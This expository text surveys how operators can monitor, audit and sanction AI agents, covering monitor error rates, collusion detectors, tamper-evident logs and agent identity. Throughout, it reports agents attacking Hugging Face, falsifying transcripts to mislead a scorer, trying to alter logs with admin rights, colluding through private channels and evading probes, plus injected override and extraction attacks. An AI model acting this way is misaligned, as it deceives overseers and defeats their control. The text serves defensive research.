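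Zhang and colleagues also tried the monitor on two small multi-agent systems. In one, an outside agent tried to obtain a secret key. In the other, a compromised agent tried to get another agent to destroy a data store by presenting this as routine maintenance. The monitor caught all 20 attacks and wrongly flagged none of 20 harmless runs, while using over 80% fewer tokens than a full audit. But the test was easy, because the harmless runs didn't include legitimate operations that look dangerous.

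### Comparing records with a written norm

A language model can apply a norm written in ordinary prose. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), the judge is GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. It receives the operator's rule, the agent's task and the history of a team chat, and returns a score from 0 to 10 for how likely it is that the agent is breaking the rule. It also gives reasons that refer to specific parts of the history, so a reviewer can go straight to the messages in question.

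The norm has to define exactly what counts as a violation. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) studies agents that check each other's work and may secretly agree to approve it. Its judge finds an agreement only if one agent promises approval and the other promises the same in response, or if one proposes a rule for both and the other explicitly accepts. An unanswered proposal doesn't count, which protects an agent that merely receives an improper offer. The judge therefore has to read the whole exchange.

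Turning a norm into fixed program rules causes a different kind of mistake. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) examines 22 runs with false alarms. In 15 of them, the user had approved a recipient in ordinary prose, but the program checked only a list of approved recipients. Another rule, meant for agents stuck in a loop, required them to change strategy after more than three identical calls. The program counted every identical call, so it flagged an agent that reread a document several times around a single edit. A panel of language models did not classify this as a violation, but the human reviewers did. Operators should expect such disagreements about their own rules and would be wise to settle them before anyone loses access.

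### Stopping an act or reviewing it afterwards

Live inspection happens before a message arrives or an action runs, so it can prevent harm. But the monitor has to decide quickly, from an unfinished conversation.

*Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) describes a live monitor that measures an agent's uncertainty instead of interpreting its messages. While an agent chooses an action, its language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. If the probabilities are spread over many options, the model is uncertain, and an uncertain agent is more likely to ruin the task for the group. The monitor uses a few statistics of this spread to estimate the group's chance of success. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the system resets the conversation and the agents try again.

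The main test was a detective game. One agent knew what the culprit looked like, another had descriptions of ten suspects, and they had to identify the culprit by exchanging questions and answers. Agents running Qwen-2.5-72B succeeded in 59.8% of games without a monitor, 70.1% with one reset allowed and 72.2% with two. Games also got longer, averaging about 24, 32 and 43 turns respectively. Resets triggered by a poor monitor raised success only to 62%, so having another try doesn't explain the improvement alone. Resetting just the agent that had triggered the alarm didn't help, apparently because the false or confusing statements were still in the conversation.

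In a second test, agents shared a fishing ground that would collapse if they overfished it. With one model, the monitor raised the share of games in which the fish survived from 35% to 55%, but there were only 20 games and the margins of error were about 20 points either way. Barbi and colleagues also tested code generation, where the gain was just 2.5%.

"Rogue" is a misleading word for these agents, which were confused and not trying to cheat. Barbi and colleagues examined 50 alarms and found false statements in 48%, pointless repetition in 16%, an agent that had lost track of its role in 8%, forgotten information in 4% and nothing wrong in the remaining 24%. An agent that cheats deliberately may be certain of its next move, in which case this monitor would have no uncertainty to detect. The method also needs the model's word probabilities, which a visiting agent's deployer would have to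 supply.

A live monitor can also predict violations before they happen. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026), the monitor estimates the probability that an agent will break a rule within its next three steps. If the risk is too high, the system intervenes, for example by generating five possible outputs and choosing the one with the fewest predicted violations. This reduced violations across the models and environments tested. Such a prediction can justify delaying an action, but it hardly justifies a penalty, because the agent has not yet broken the rule.

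Later review cannot interrupt an exchange, but it lets the reviewer see the whole exchange and its outcome, with time to think. OpenAI reviews its internal coding agents this way, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports. GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, and passes suspicious cases to people. A review on that schedule could have cancelled the false credit in the DeepMind run, but it might well have come too late to stop the cheating, which was over in 27 minutes.

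The largest later review so far concerns an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied how about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had organised themselves on a message board. The board held more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators sorted these with a classifier and traced assignments from agent to agent, which revealed a pattern that no single message could have shown. One agent had sent about 10% of all assignments during the periods when it was active, and of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that came from it directly or through other agents.

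They describe the classifier as especially unreliable at separating two related kinds of activity, and they had to reconstruct when messages were sent. This kind of review also depends on records that the agents have not altered. Still, six days of work at OpenAI's offices was enough to establish who coordinated the group and how the attack developed.

An operator will probably want both live inspection and later review. Live inspection makes most sense for irreversible actions, such as payments and deletions. Later review can handle everything else, and it is a much better basis for deciding whom to penalise.

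### Why most flags may be wrong

Gosmar and Dahl's test of sentinels appears to show perfect detection, with the monitor detecting all 162 attacks that the researchers injected. The monitor checked messages on a channel shared by three agents planning a trip. It combined fixed text patterns, a check for sudden bursts of messages and an optional assessment by GPT-4. The attacks included 110 attempts to override an agent's instructions, 49 to extract secrets and 3 to elicit false factual claims.

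This result proves very little, because the test contained no harmless messages. A program that flagged everything would also have scored 100%. Three false-claim attempts are also too few to establish a detection rate, since a monitor that catches half of such attempts would catch all three one time in eight. Gosmar and Dahl did not measure how much each of the three methods contributed to the result, and they switched off quarantine, so they did not test the response to an alarm. They acknowledge these limits and describe the experiment as preliminary.

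The false-positive rate matters so much because violations are usually rare. Suppose agents send 10,000 messages, of which 50 are violations, and the monitor catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags only 2% of the other messages. It would correctly flag 45 violations, but it would also flag 199 of the 9,950 harmless messages. About 18% of its 244 flags would be correct.

An operator that excluded an agent for every flag would make more than four mistakes for each correct decision. For even half of the flags to be correct, the monitor's false-positive rate would have to be about 0.45%.

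More than half of the runs that Zhang and colleagues used to test their monitor were unsafe, so most of its flags (59 of 63) were correct. If only one run in 200 were unsafe and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, about 6% of its flags would be correct.

For this reason, a flag should lead to a second check before any sanction. If the second check in the example confirms 90% of the correct flags and dismisses 95% of the false ones, about 40 correct flags and 10 false ones remain, so roughly 80% of the resulting sanctions are justified. Overall detection falls from 90% to 81%, which lowers the deterrent by a tenth. This seems worthwhile, because false sanctions fall from 199 to 10, and wrongful exclusions also weaken deterrence. The second check is also practical, since it covers only 244 of the 10,000 messages.

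These figures assume that the two checks make independent mistakes. If the operator runs the same model again on the same message, it will probably get the same wrong answer, much as Doug and Mira confirmed each other's worthless identity check. The second check should use new information, such as the rest of the conversation, the linked tool calls or the deployer's explanation. For a severe penalty, the operator should probably have a person decide. In the meantime, it can hold the message or suspend one permission, which delays an innocent agent but is easy to reverse.

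A second check doesn't catch the violations that the monitor missed, and these are hard to count. In the example, the monitor misses 5 violations among 9,756 unflagged messages, and a random sample of 500 of these would usually contain none. A better way to measure detection is to plant known violations among ordinary traffic. Gosmar and Dahl did roughly this, but without the ordinary traffic.

### Violations that no single message contains

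Agents can also commit a violation together when each one's contribution is harmless on its own. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) tests eight language models in workflows that cross departmental boundaries, where each agent knows only its own department's policy. In some cases, combining innocuous pieces of data can reveal sensitive information. Violation rates for this kind of case ranged from 15% to 85%. A monitor that checks one agent's messages against one department's policy would miss the problem for the same reason the agents do. It needs the records and norms of all the departments involved.

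Collusion, in which agents secretly coordinate to bring about a result the operator hasn't approved, is even harder to detect because the agents have a reason to hide it. Agents may also discuss colluding without carrying it out. *Colosseum* (2026) observes agents through a shared message board and compares their behaviour with what would best serve the group's common goal. This comparison distinguishes attempts that have no effect from coordination that changes what the agents do. An operator has to decide whether its norm forbids the attempt or only the effect, since each requires different evidence.

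*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) is the most careful test of collusion monitors. Committees of three to eight agents discussed a case in public for four rounds and then voted for one of two options. In 1,000 runs, some members had secret instructions to push the committee towards the option the evidence didn't support. When two or more members had these instructions, they also had a private channel that the monitor couldn't read. Another 1,900 runs contained no collusion, although some included agents that received the same instructions but refused to follow them.

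Language models that read the public discussion detected collusion well only after the vote, when the outcome already revealed it. Their AUROC, the probability that a monitor rates a random colluding run as more suspicious than a random honest one, was 0.97 after the vote, but a simple rule that flagged any vote for the wrong option scored 0.99. Before the vote, the language models scored 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing. With the threshold set to allow false alarms in 1% of honest runs, one of the two models caught 10% of the attempts and the other caught 25%.

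The models may have read the messages well and still missed collusion, because in 57% of the attempts no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman also built a classifier that used a record of which option every member had supported in every round, and at the same false-alarm rate it caught only 5%. Most of the attempts without public arguments for the target option failed, and they made up only 19% of the successful ones. Later review therefore has a much better chance of finding collusion that worked, although the committee has already voted by then.

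Some researchers try to get around this with probes, small classifiers that read the internal activations of an agent's model, which are the numbers it computes while producing text. The best probe caught 86% of attempts before the vote at the same 1% rate of false alarms. However, it was mostly detecting that an agent had received the secret instructions. Once Mohsin and Rahman removed the instructions from the agents' input, the probe could barely distinguish colluders from agents that had refused, and its AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. Their reconstruction of another published detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of agents that had refused.

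An institution that relied on such a detector would punish agents for receiving an improper proposal, even if they turned it down. A probe trained on agents that were free to choose came closer to detecting the decision, but it caught only 45% of attempts. Probes also need access to the internals of every agent's model, which an operator won't have if the agents run on other companies' closed models.

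Agents that know about a probe are harder to catch. When Mohsin and Rahman told all the agents that they were being monitored, detection fell from 87% to 71%, and to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade the monitor. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. An institution that wants to deter violations has to tell agents that it is watching, so it should test its monitor on agents that know about it, including some that try to evade it.

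Agents may also communicate in ways that a monitor does not recognise. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) found that even strong language models reading the transcript could miss such communication.

*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) proposes a test for covert collusion that doesn't require deciphering the messages. An investigator rewords one message from a logged run without changing its meaning and replays the recipient's decision, then does the same with an uninvolved agent in the recipient's place. If only the recipient reacts to the new wording, the sender and recipient probably share a private understanding. In a simulated market, the two reactions differed by 0.48 to 0.59 when the sellers had such an understanding and by close to zero when they did not.

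The test detects only private channels, so it misses collusion that doesn't need one, such as sellers keeping prices high because they share the profits. The investigator must also rerun the agents with their original prompts, which in a shared environment requires the deployers' cooperation. The test is therefore better suited to investigating agents already under suspicion than to screening everyone's messages.

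## Can the records be trusted?

An agent that expects a monitoring program to judge it by its records has a reason to falsify them. Its deployer may have a reason too, and so may the program's operator, if a deployer it has excluded disputes the decision. Records that are good enough for debugging may therefore be too weak to justify a sanction.

### What a record has to contain

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Any of the three agents could be at fault, and the user can't find out which if the only log entry is "ticket purchased".

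Kühlewind and Birkholz propose four types of record. Interaction records hold prompts, approvals, refusals and conversations between agents. Action records cover what an agent did at a service, such as creating a calendar event. Delegation records identify who gave authority to whom, for what purpose and until when. Authorisation transition records list every change in an agent's permissions, including revocation. All records from one job share an identifier, and each links to the event that triggered it, so an auditor can trace a purchase through several agents to the user's original request.

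The order of events matters as much as their content. In the sample records that Kühlewind and Birkholz provide, an agent creates a calendar event at 10:00, and the user approves its permission to write to the calendar at 10:02. The samples only illustrate the format, and the order is probably an oversight. In a real case, acting two minutes before approval could make an otherwise permitted action a violation.

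*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines five dimensions of auditability, all of which a system needs before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict.

| Dimension | What the auditor must establish | A record that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did | The log lists a database call but not the query or the result |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context it acted | The log lists an email but not the earlier version that a policy check blocked |
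| Policy checkability | Whether the action broke a rule | The rule requires approval, but the log has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible | The log names the agent that made a call but not the agent that assigned the task |
| Evidence integrity | Whether the evidence is trustworthy | Anyone with access to the database can change entries unnoticed |

For rules that a program can check, Nian and colleagues allow three verdicts: comply, violate and undecidable. They prove that if every relevant entry lacks a field the rule depends on, the verdict is undecidable, no matter how many events the log contains. They admit that this is not a deep result, but it means that before opening an environment, the operator should check that the log will have the fields needed to apply each norm.

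If the operator treats undecidable cases as compliance, deployers can benefit from leaving fields out. If it treats them as violations, it punishes agents for poor record-keeping. The operator can avoid most of this problem by recording the necessary fields itself and rejecting requests that lack them.

### Who writes the record

An agent's own log may be accurate, and it may be the only source on the agent's reasoning, but the agent or its deployer decided what went into it. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that such records are useful but can't settle a dispute with a third party. In their architecture, the services an agent uses also record each request as it arrives, independently of what the agent reports.

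A gateway that every message must pass through can write a log entry before it forwards the message, so the agent cannot reword or omit the entry. If an agent claims that it sent a confidential file only to its owner, the gateway's log contains the actual recipient. But the gateway cannot record what the agent does on its deployer's machine or says through another channel. The gateway also belongs to the operator, which is a party to any dispute about a sanction.

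Recording tool calls before they run need not slow agents down much. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs. Aegis scans the call's contents, applies a set of rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It records the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than about 23 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the added delay would not be noticeable. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

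Aegis is weaker at establishing who was responsible. It records which agent made a call and in which session, but not the full chain of delegation that led to the call. In the flight example, it could identify the agent that bought the ticket, but not the agent that had passed on the wrong instructions.

### Making changes visible

Someone may still try to change a gateway's log after the event. An append-only log is a partial defence, because its software accepts new entries but won't delete or reorder old ones. This stops agents and ordinary users, but an administrator who controls the underlying storage may be able to bypass the software.

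With digital signatures, whoever writes an entry uses a secret key to compute a signature from its text. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one character of the text has changed. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this text, though that person may have stolen the key.

A hash chain protects the order of entries as well as their content. It uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always has the same fingerprint, and it is practically impossible to find a second text that shares it. Each fingerprint in the chain covers both the current entry and the previous fingerprint:

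hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, mₙ),

where mₙ is the nth entry, hₙ is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. The first fingerprint covers only the first entry.

Suppose a log contains three messages between agents A and B, and a forger later rewrites the second to hide a bribe. The fingerprints in this table are made up and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Stored fingerprint | Recomputed after the change |
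|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sends B a report to review | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | B asks for 50 credits to approve it (changed to: B asks for more time) | b04d | 91f3 |
| 3 | A pays B 50 credits | 2fa9 | e86c |

An auditor who recomputes the fingerprints will notice that the second no longer matches. The forger could replace b04d with 91f3, but then the third wouldn't match, because it depends on the second. If the forger replaces the third as well, the log is consistent again, and only someone who kept a copy of the original final fingerprint, 2fa9, can tell that anything has changed.

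For this reason, somebody outside the forger's reach needs a copy of the latest fingerprint. The copy also guards against a forger who deletes the last few entries, which the chain alone wouldn't reveal because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. Signing the fingerprints stops a forger who doesn't have the key, but it doesn't stop an operator from rewriting its own log, because the operator has the key.

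Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026) describes one version of this safeguard, a gateway sold by the software company Traefik Labs. The gateway sends fingerprints of its logs to a separate log, which independently run witnesses can check. The company says the witnesses can detect a rewritten or shortened history even if the operator controls both the log and the signing key. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose something similar, a transparency log that issues a receipt for every record and shows everyone the same history, so an operator can't give an accused deployer one version of events and an auditor another. Where a single log might be compromised, they recommend using several and checking that they agree.

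These are old techniques, but few agent systems use them. Nian and colleagues surveyed earlier work on evaluating, controlling and auditing AI systems, and found only two approaches with any such protection.

### False entries and missing entries

Signatures and hash chains can prove that an entry has not changed since someone wrote it, but not that it was true. If a faulty gateway attributes a message to the wrong agent, the chain preserves the mistake. Kühlewind and Birkholz partly address this with attestation, which is signed evidence of which software produced a record and how it was configured at the time. Attestation makes it harder to replace the gateway with a program that falsifies records, but it doesn't help if the gateway accurately records an agent's lie.

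These tools also can't prove that the log is complete. If the gateway had never recorded B's request for 50 credits, the chain would run straight from the report to the payment, and every fingerprint would match. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with measuring how much of an agent's activity a log covers, because an unrecorded step looks the same as one that never happened. They suggest that systems may need to mark the beginning and end of each phase, so that an auditor who finds a beginning without an end knows something is missing.

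Comparing records from independent sources also helps. If A's log and B's log both contain a message that the gateway's log lacks, the auditor has a reason to investigate the gateway, though the mismatch doesn't show which record is wrong. Kühlewind and Birkholz also concede that their architecture can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with collusion among all the record keepers.

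### Working from poor or missing logs

Nian and colleagues argue that most agent systems are not ready for an audit. They cite a scan of six open-source agent projects that found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. In 64% of cases, the problem was that a tool accepted unchecked input from the language model. They reason that a system that fails basic security checks is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

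The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The scan looked for security flaws and did not measure the quality of any project's logs. Only 134 of the findings were in the highest confidence tier. The six projects included research software, such as the benchmark MLAgentBench, but no commercial services.

Nian and colleagues also tested whether an auditor can recover information when the logs are missing. While each agent generates text, the system slightly shifts the probabilities of its words according to a secret key. The shifts form a statistical pattern, which an auditor with the register of keys can use to work out which agent wrote which part of a finished document. In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82–87% of the text to the correct agent. It also recovered the order of the agents' passages fairly accurately, but not who had sent messages to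 whom.

The method's accuracy in attributing text to agents fell to 21–24% in a test that removed all identifying information, compared with 0–4% for other methods. This might give an investigator a lead, but it would be a very poor basis for ruling anyone out. The method also works only if the pattern it detects is in the text from the start, which in a shared environment requires every deployer's cooperation. Nian and colleagues did not test it against an agent that tries to remove or imitate the pattern.

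Nian and colleagues built all three tools themselves and have not yet carried out a complete audit of a working system. They call for independent replication, which seems especially important for the Aegis results because an operator might rely on them when deciding whether to put a recorder in front of every tool call.

### Reading the records of 1,200 agents

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good test of how much people can learn from imperfect records. Wijk and colleagues (two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research) spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

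They had two main sources: OpenAI's copy of the agents' message board, with its more than 70,000 messages and files, and a set of about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. To look for gaps, they chose 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. From this they concluded that the set included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts covered only a little over 90% of what the agents did there, partly because technical resets had wiped some of the agents' recent activity.

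About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, although all the ones the investigators found were small-scale tests and easy to recognise. The agents were trying to mislead an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read the transcripts. Agents have a similar motive to falsify their records under an institution that does read them and punishes agents based on what they contain.

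The copy of the board was also open to some doubt. By July 19, the day before OpenAI made the copy, agents had gained administrator rights that could have let them change or delete messages. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to do so and fail. They consider it unlikely that agents altered the board in any important way, but they can't rule it out. A hash chain with fingerprints stored elsewhere could have settled the question. But the board was in a software repository that OpenAI had never intended for agents' conversations, so nobody had set it up to preserve them.

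Three people could not have read all this in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and checked what they could by hand. The agents used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. These AI readers made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when preparing an early graph, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and one summary did not make clear that the behaviour it described was malicious and deceptive.

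GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and made up about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had. An institution could reduce this risk by using a different company's model to read the records. AI readers seem good enough to reconstruct how a large group behaved, but their summaries are too unreliable to justify penalising a particular agent.

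The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their evidence. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and supplied all the data. It first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had chosen, and provided the much larger set only for the third visit, after they had pointed out what was missing. The investigators praise OpenAI's openness, and revised their report substantially as more data arrived. If they had stopped after the first visit as planned, they would have understood the incident much less well.

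### Records that cross company boundaries

OpenAI could at least collect all its records in one place. In the flight example, three companies would each hold part of the evidence, possibly in incompatible formats. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the Internet, discussed this problem in a session called AUDIT at its November 2026 meeting in San Francisco.

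Kühlewind had first requested such a session in May, in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026). She argued that system logs, tracing tools and authorisation systems each record part of what happens, but offer no common way to connect a user's intent with the chain of delegation, the permissions in force and the resulting actions. The IETF declined the request on July 6.

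The November session was a "birds of a feather" meeting, a preliminary discussion that can lead to a formal working group. The IETF agenda excluded presentations of draft solutions. It listed an architecture overview and three use cases: individual users, companies that let agents set up cloud services, and the auditing of audio and text. The longest item was a 30-minute open discussion of the group's scope and proposed charter.

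Kühlewind and Birkholz propose agreeing on common formats for audit records and on a way to pass the linking identifiers from one service to the next. The identifiers could be sent in the headers of web requests or in access tokens, the credentials that many services already check. They also suggest a common interface for auditors to search records by agent, user, tool or time. Their draft has no official standing at the IETF, and it covers only how to establish what happened after the fact, not how to use the records to stop an agent while it is acting.

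American officials are also at an early stage. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology received about 650 responses to a paper on agent identity and is still looking for baseline requirements, including how to identify agents, tell them apart from people and establish who delegated a task to them.

Better tracing can reduce privacy. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, a reflection on the IETF meeting, Flanagan (2026) worries that services could use the same identifiers to link a person's activities across the web. An agent's instructions can reveal far more than a browsing history. In her example, someone asks an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out.

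Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that a transparency log could store only the fingerprint of a conversation, while the text is kept elsewhere under tighter control. Anyone who can read the log can still see that an interaction took place at a certain time. They also suggest giving an agent a different identifier at each service when nobody needs to link its activities. Such identifiers could be enough for an operator that only wants to exclude offenders from its own environment, but operators that share exclusion lists could not tell that an agent applying to one of them had been excluded by another.

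## What ties a penalty to the right agent?

A marketplace operator that decides to exclude an agent has to tell its software what to refuse. Suppose a shop runs three copies of a purchasing agent in the marketplace. All three use the same commercial language model, log in to the same account and sign messages with the same secret key. One of them cheats a supplier. The operator could ban the model, the copy, the key, the account or the shop, with very different results.

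| What the operator bans | What the ban does | How the offender gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Shuts out every agent that runs on it, including those of innocent deployers | Switches to another model or alters this one slightly |
| The running copy | Stops that copy, with its memory and unfinished task | Starts another copy with the same instructions |
| The key | Stops anyone who holds the key, including a thief | Generates a new key, if the operator accepts unregistered ones |
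| The account | Shuts out every copy that uses the account | Opens another account |
| The deployer | Shuts out all its agents, including future ones | Sets up a new company or borrows someone else's identity |

Narrower bans are useful for stopping ongoing harm. If a stranger has hijacked one copy with a malicious message, the operator should shut down that copy, because banning the deployer would punish a victim. Banning the model makes sense only when the harm comes from a flaw in the model itself, for instance if it obeys anyone who writes to it. To deter future harm, the ban has to apply to the deployer, which usually continues to operate in the environment even when its agents don't.

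### Naming a copy and naming its deployer

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for every instance of an AI system. For a chatbot, an instance is roughly one session with one user. One part of the ID would identify the system and another part would identify the instance. The ID would also contain or link to information such as past incidents, safety certificates and the IDs of any agents that created the instance.

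Existing identifiers don't tie a penalty to the right agent. A user's account covers everything their agents do, and an API token, a kind of password that software presents to a service, doesn't identify an agent across services. If an agent malfunctions and floods discussion boards with spam, each board can revoke its token, but the agent can keep posting elsewhere. With an ID that works across services, several boards could report the same instance of the agent to the company that hosts it, and the company could shut it down.

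Such an ID is worthless if others can misuse it. Chan and colleagues consider three attacks: changing an ID on its way to the recipient, forging one in somebody else's name, and attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against changes in transit, and digital signatures protect against forgery. To stop one agent from using another's ID, the system has to bind the ID cryptographically to each output of the agent it belongs to.

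An instance ID doesn't have to reveal whom the agent works for. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adds that link by extending OpenID Connect, a widely used protocol for logging in to one service with an account from another. In the example, the shop's owner would log in to an identity provider, which would issue a signed token with information about her. She would then register the agent with the provider, and the agent would get a token describing what it is and perhaps what it cannot do.

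Finally, she would sign a delegation token that refers to the other two tokens, such as by their fingerprints, and sets out what the agent may do for her and until when. It can also specify where a service should check whether she has withdrawn her permission. When the agent arrives, the marketplace verifies the signatures to confirm that the agent acts for her. A false display name like the one that fooled Ash would not be enough, because an impostor would also need the owner's secret key.

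The weak point is how the provider verifies the owner's identity. South and colleagues allow for anything from an email account to a more robust digital identity. If the provider checks only an email address, the credential gives the marketplace cryptographic proof only that the agent belongs to that address. Anyone could have opened the address a minute earlier, so the deployer can still disappear.

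The law already tends to hold deployers responsible. South and colleagues cite a dispute in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The judge disagreed, because the chatbot was part of the airline's digital infrastructure. The chatbot's deployer was obvious in that case, but in an open marketplace somebody has to establish who deployed an agent before anything goes wrong.

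### Where the standards stand

According to *AI Identity* (2026), an agent's behaviour cannot prove its identity, because the same prompt may lead to different actions each time. Most standards work therefore treats agents as workloads, meaning programs that a company's own infrastructure identifies with certificates. One scheme, SPIFFE, gives each workload a name that looks like a web address. A proposal called AIMS adds credentials that name both the agent and the person or organisation that owns it.

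Existing client identifiers have not always distinguished a program from a particular running copy of it, and this still causes problems. Flanagan reports that two IETF working groups, one for delegated access and one for workload identity, discussed the assumptions behind these identifiers in a joint session at the November 2026 meeting. It is also unclear what a service needs to know about a subagent that an agent creates for part of a task.

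Companies have moved faster on payments. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists a checkout standard from OpenAI and Stripe, a Visa protocol that authenticates agents to merchants, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a user signs a mandate tied to the contents of a transaction. However, *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, found no widely adopted reference implementation of Google's protocol as of early 2026. An operator also can't tell from proof that a customer authorised a purchase whether it banned the same customer last month.

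A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* said it was too early to tell whether identity frameworks for agents would work at scale. That still seems right a year later. An operator can issue its own credentials, but it cannot yet rely on a common standard to recognise agents from elsewhere.

### When is a modified agent a new agent?

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) point out in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* that developers can copy, modify or restart an agent at almost no cost. If an operator sanctions "Model A", the model's developer might change 1% of the parameters and deploy it as "Model A.1" with a clean record. There is no agreement on how much an agent has to change before it counts as a new one.

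*Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes a very strict rule that treats a program's code as its identity. The system produces a cryptographic proof of which code ran and links it to an operator who has passed a biometric check. This would expose a deployer that gets one agent certified and then secretly runs another. The rule is much less useful for recognising a returning offender, because even a trivial edit to the code creates a new identity. A looser rule that treated similar agents as the same could give unrelated deployers' agents a single identity, since thousands of deployers may build almost identical agents on one popular model.

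An operator can avoid the question by attaching the record to the deployer. Model A.1 then inherits its deployer's history, however much its parameters have changed. A deployer that has repaired the agent can present evidence of the repair and ask for another chance.

### Which agent caused a joint outcome?

Even with a perfect register of deployers, the operator can't tell whom to penalise when several agents cause a violation together. Idowu and colleagues call this the attribution problem. Investigators of a human cartel can trace decisions to individuals, but it is extremely hard to work out which parts of a neural network, or which episodes in its training, led to collusion. Agents with the same training data may also act alike without coordinating. Sanctions without clear attribution could therefore be arbitrary and penalise deployers for behaviour they never programmed.

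An operator mainly needs to know which participant did what, while developers need to know what went wrong inside a model so they can repair it. Idowu and colleagues mention replaying an episode under different conditions as one way to investigate. For example, the operator could remove one agent's messages and see whether the outcome changes.

A test that asks whether the outcome would have changed without one agent's action can clear everyone. Suppose five agents vote on a fraudulent payment that needs three votes, and four of them have taken bribes to approve it. If the operator removes any one of the bribed votes, the payment still goes through, so no single vote appears to have caused it. A norm against accepting bribes works better than a norm against fraudulent outcomes, because the operator can prove separately that each agent took a bribe.

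Sometimes the records narrow the suspects to three agents but don't identify the guilty one. In the running example, permanent exclusion deterred gains of up to 18 when the institution caught 25% of violations. If the operator excludes one of the three suspects at random, the guilty agent's risk of exclusion falls to about 8%, and the penalty deters gains only up to 6. Excluding all three again deters gains of up to 18, but two innocent agents lose their access.

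Agents that create other agents raise a similar difficulty. Chan and colleagues describe a user whose agent starts several subagents, possibly hosted by different companies, and has each of them make scam phone calls. If every subagent's ID links to the agent that created it, investigators can follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The user can break a link by copying text by hand into a new session, or can choose a host that doesn't issue IDs. A telephone service could respond by refusing to connect agents that don't have IDs.

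### Many names at once

A deployer that can easily get identities can also use many of them at once, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Within an institution, the deployer could use false identities to vouch for its own honesty, outvote other members or spread its violations across so many accounts that none has a bad record. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) mentions a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating synthetic music and streaming it from multiple fake accounts.

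Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* shows that without a central authority to certify identities, one participant can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions. One of these is that all participants have roughly equal resources. An entry test that requires computation, for example, works only if no participant has enough computing power to pass it many times.

The operator of a shared environment can act as the central authority, or choose one, so Douceur's result doesn't rule out a solution here. But someone must still check that each applicant is new. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no method for this, and that in practice the check requires a manual or in-person process, which may be expensive and slow in a large system. The authority also has to discover and revoke lost or stolen identities.

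### Coming back under a new name

A banned deployer can return just by taking a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) examines this problem on the early Internet and describes a woman who pretended to have an eating disorder to gain sympathy in a support group. When members found out, they drove her away, and she joined another group with a different story.

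In their model, players are paired at random in every period to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. A fixed share of players then leaves and is replaced by newcomers. Everyone can look up what each name has done before. If names are permanent, players can sustain full cooperation by punishing a cheater once, in the next period, as long as no more than half of the players leave per period. If new names are free, this punishment fails because a player can cheat and return under a new name as a newcomer whom everyone trusts.

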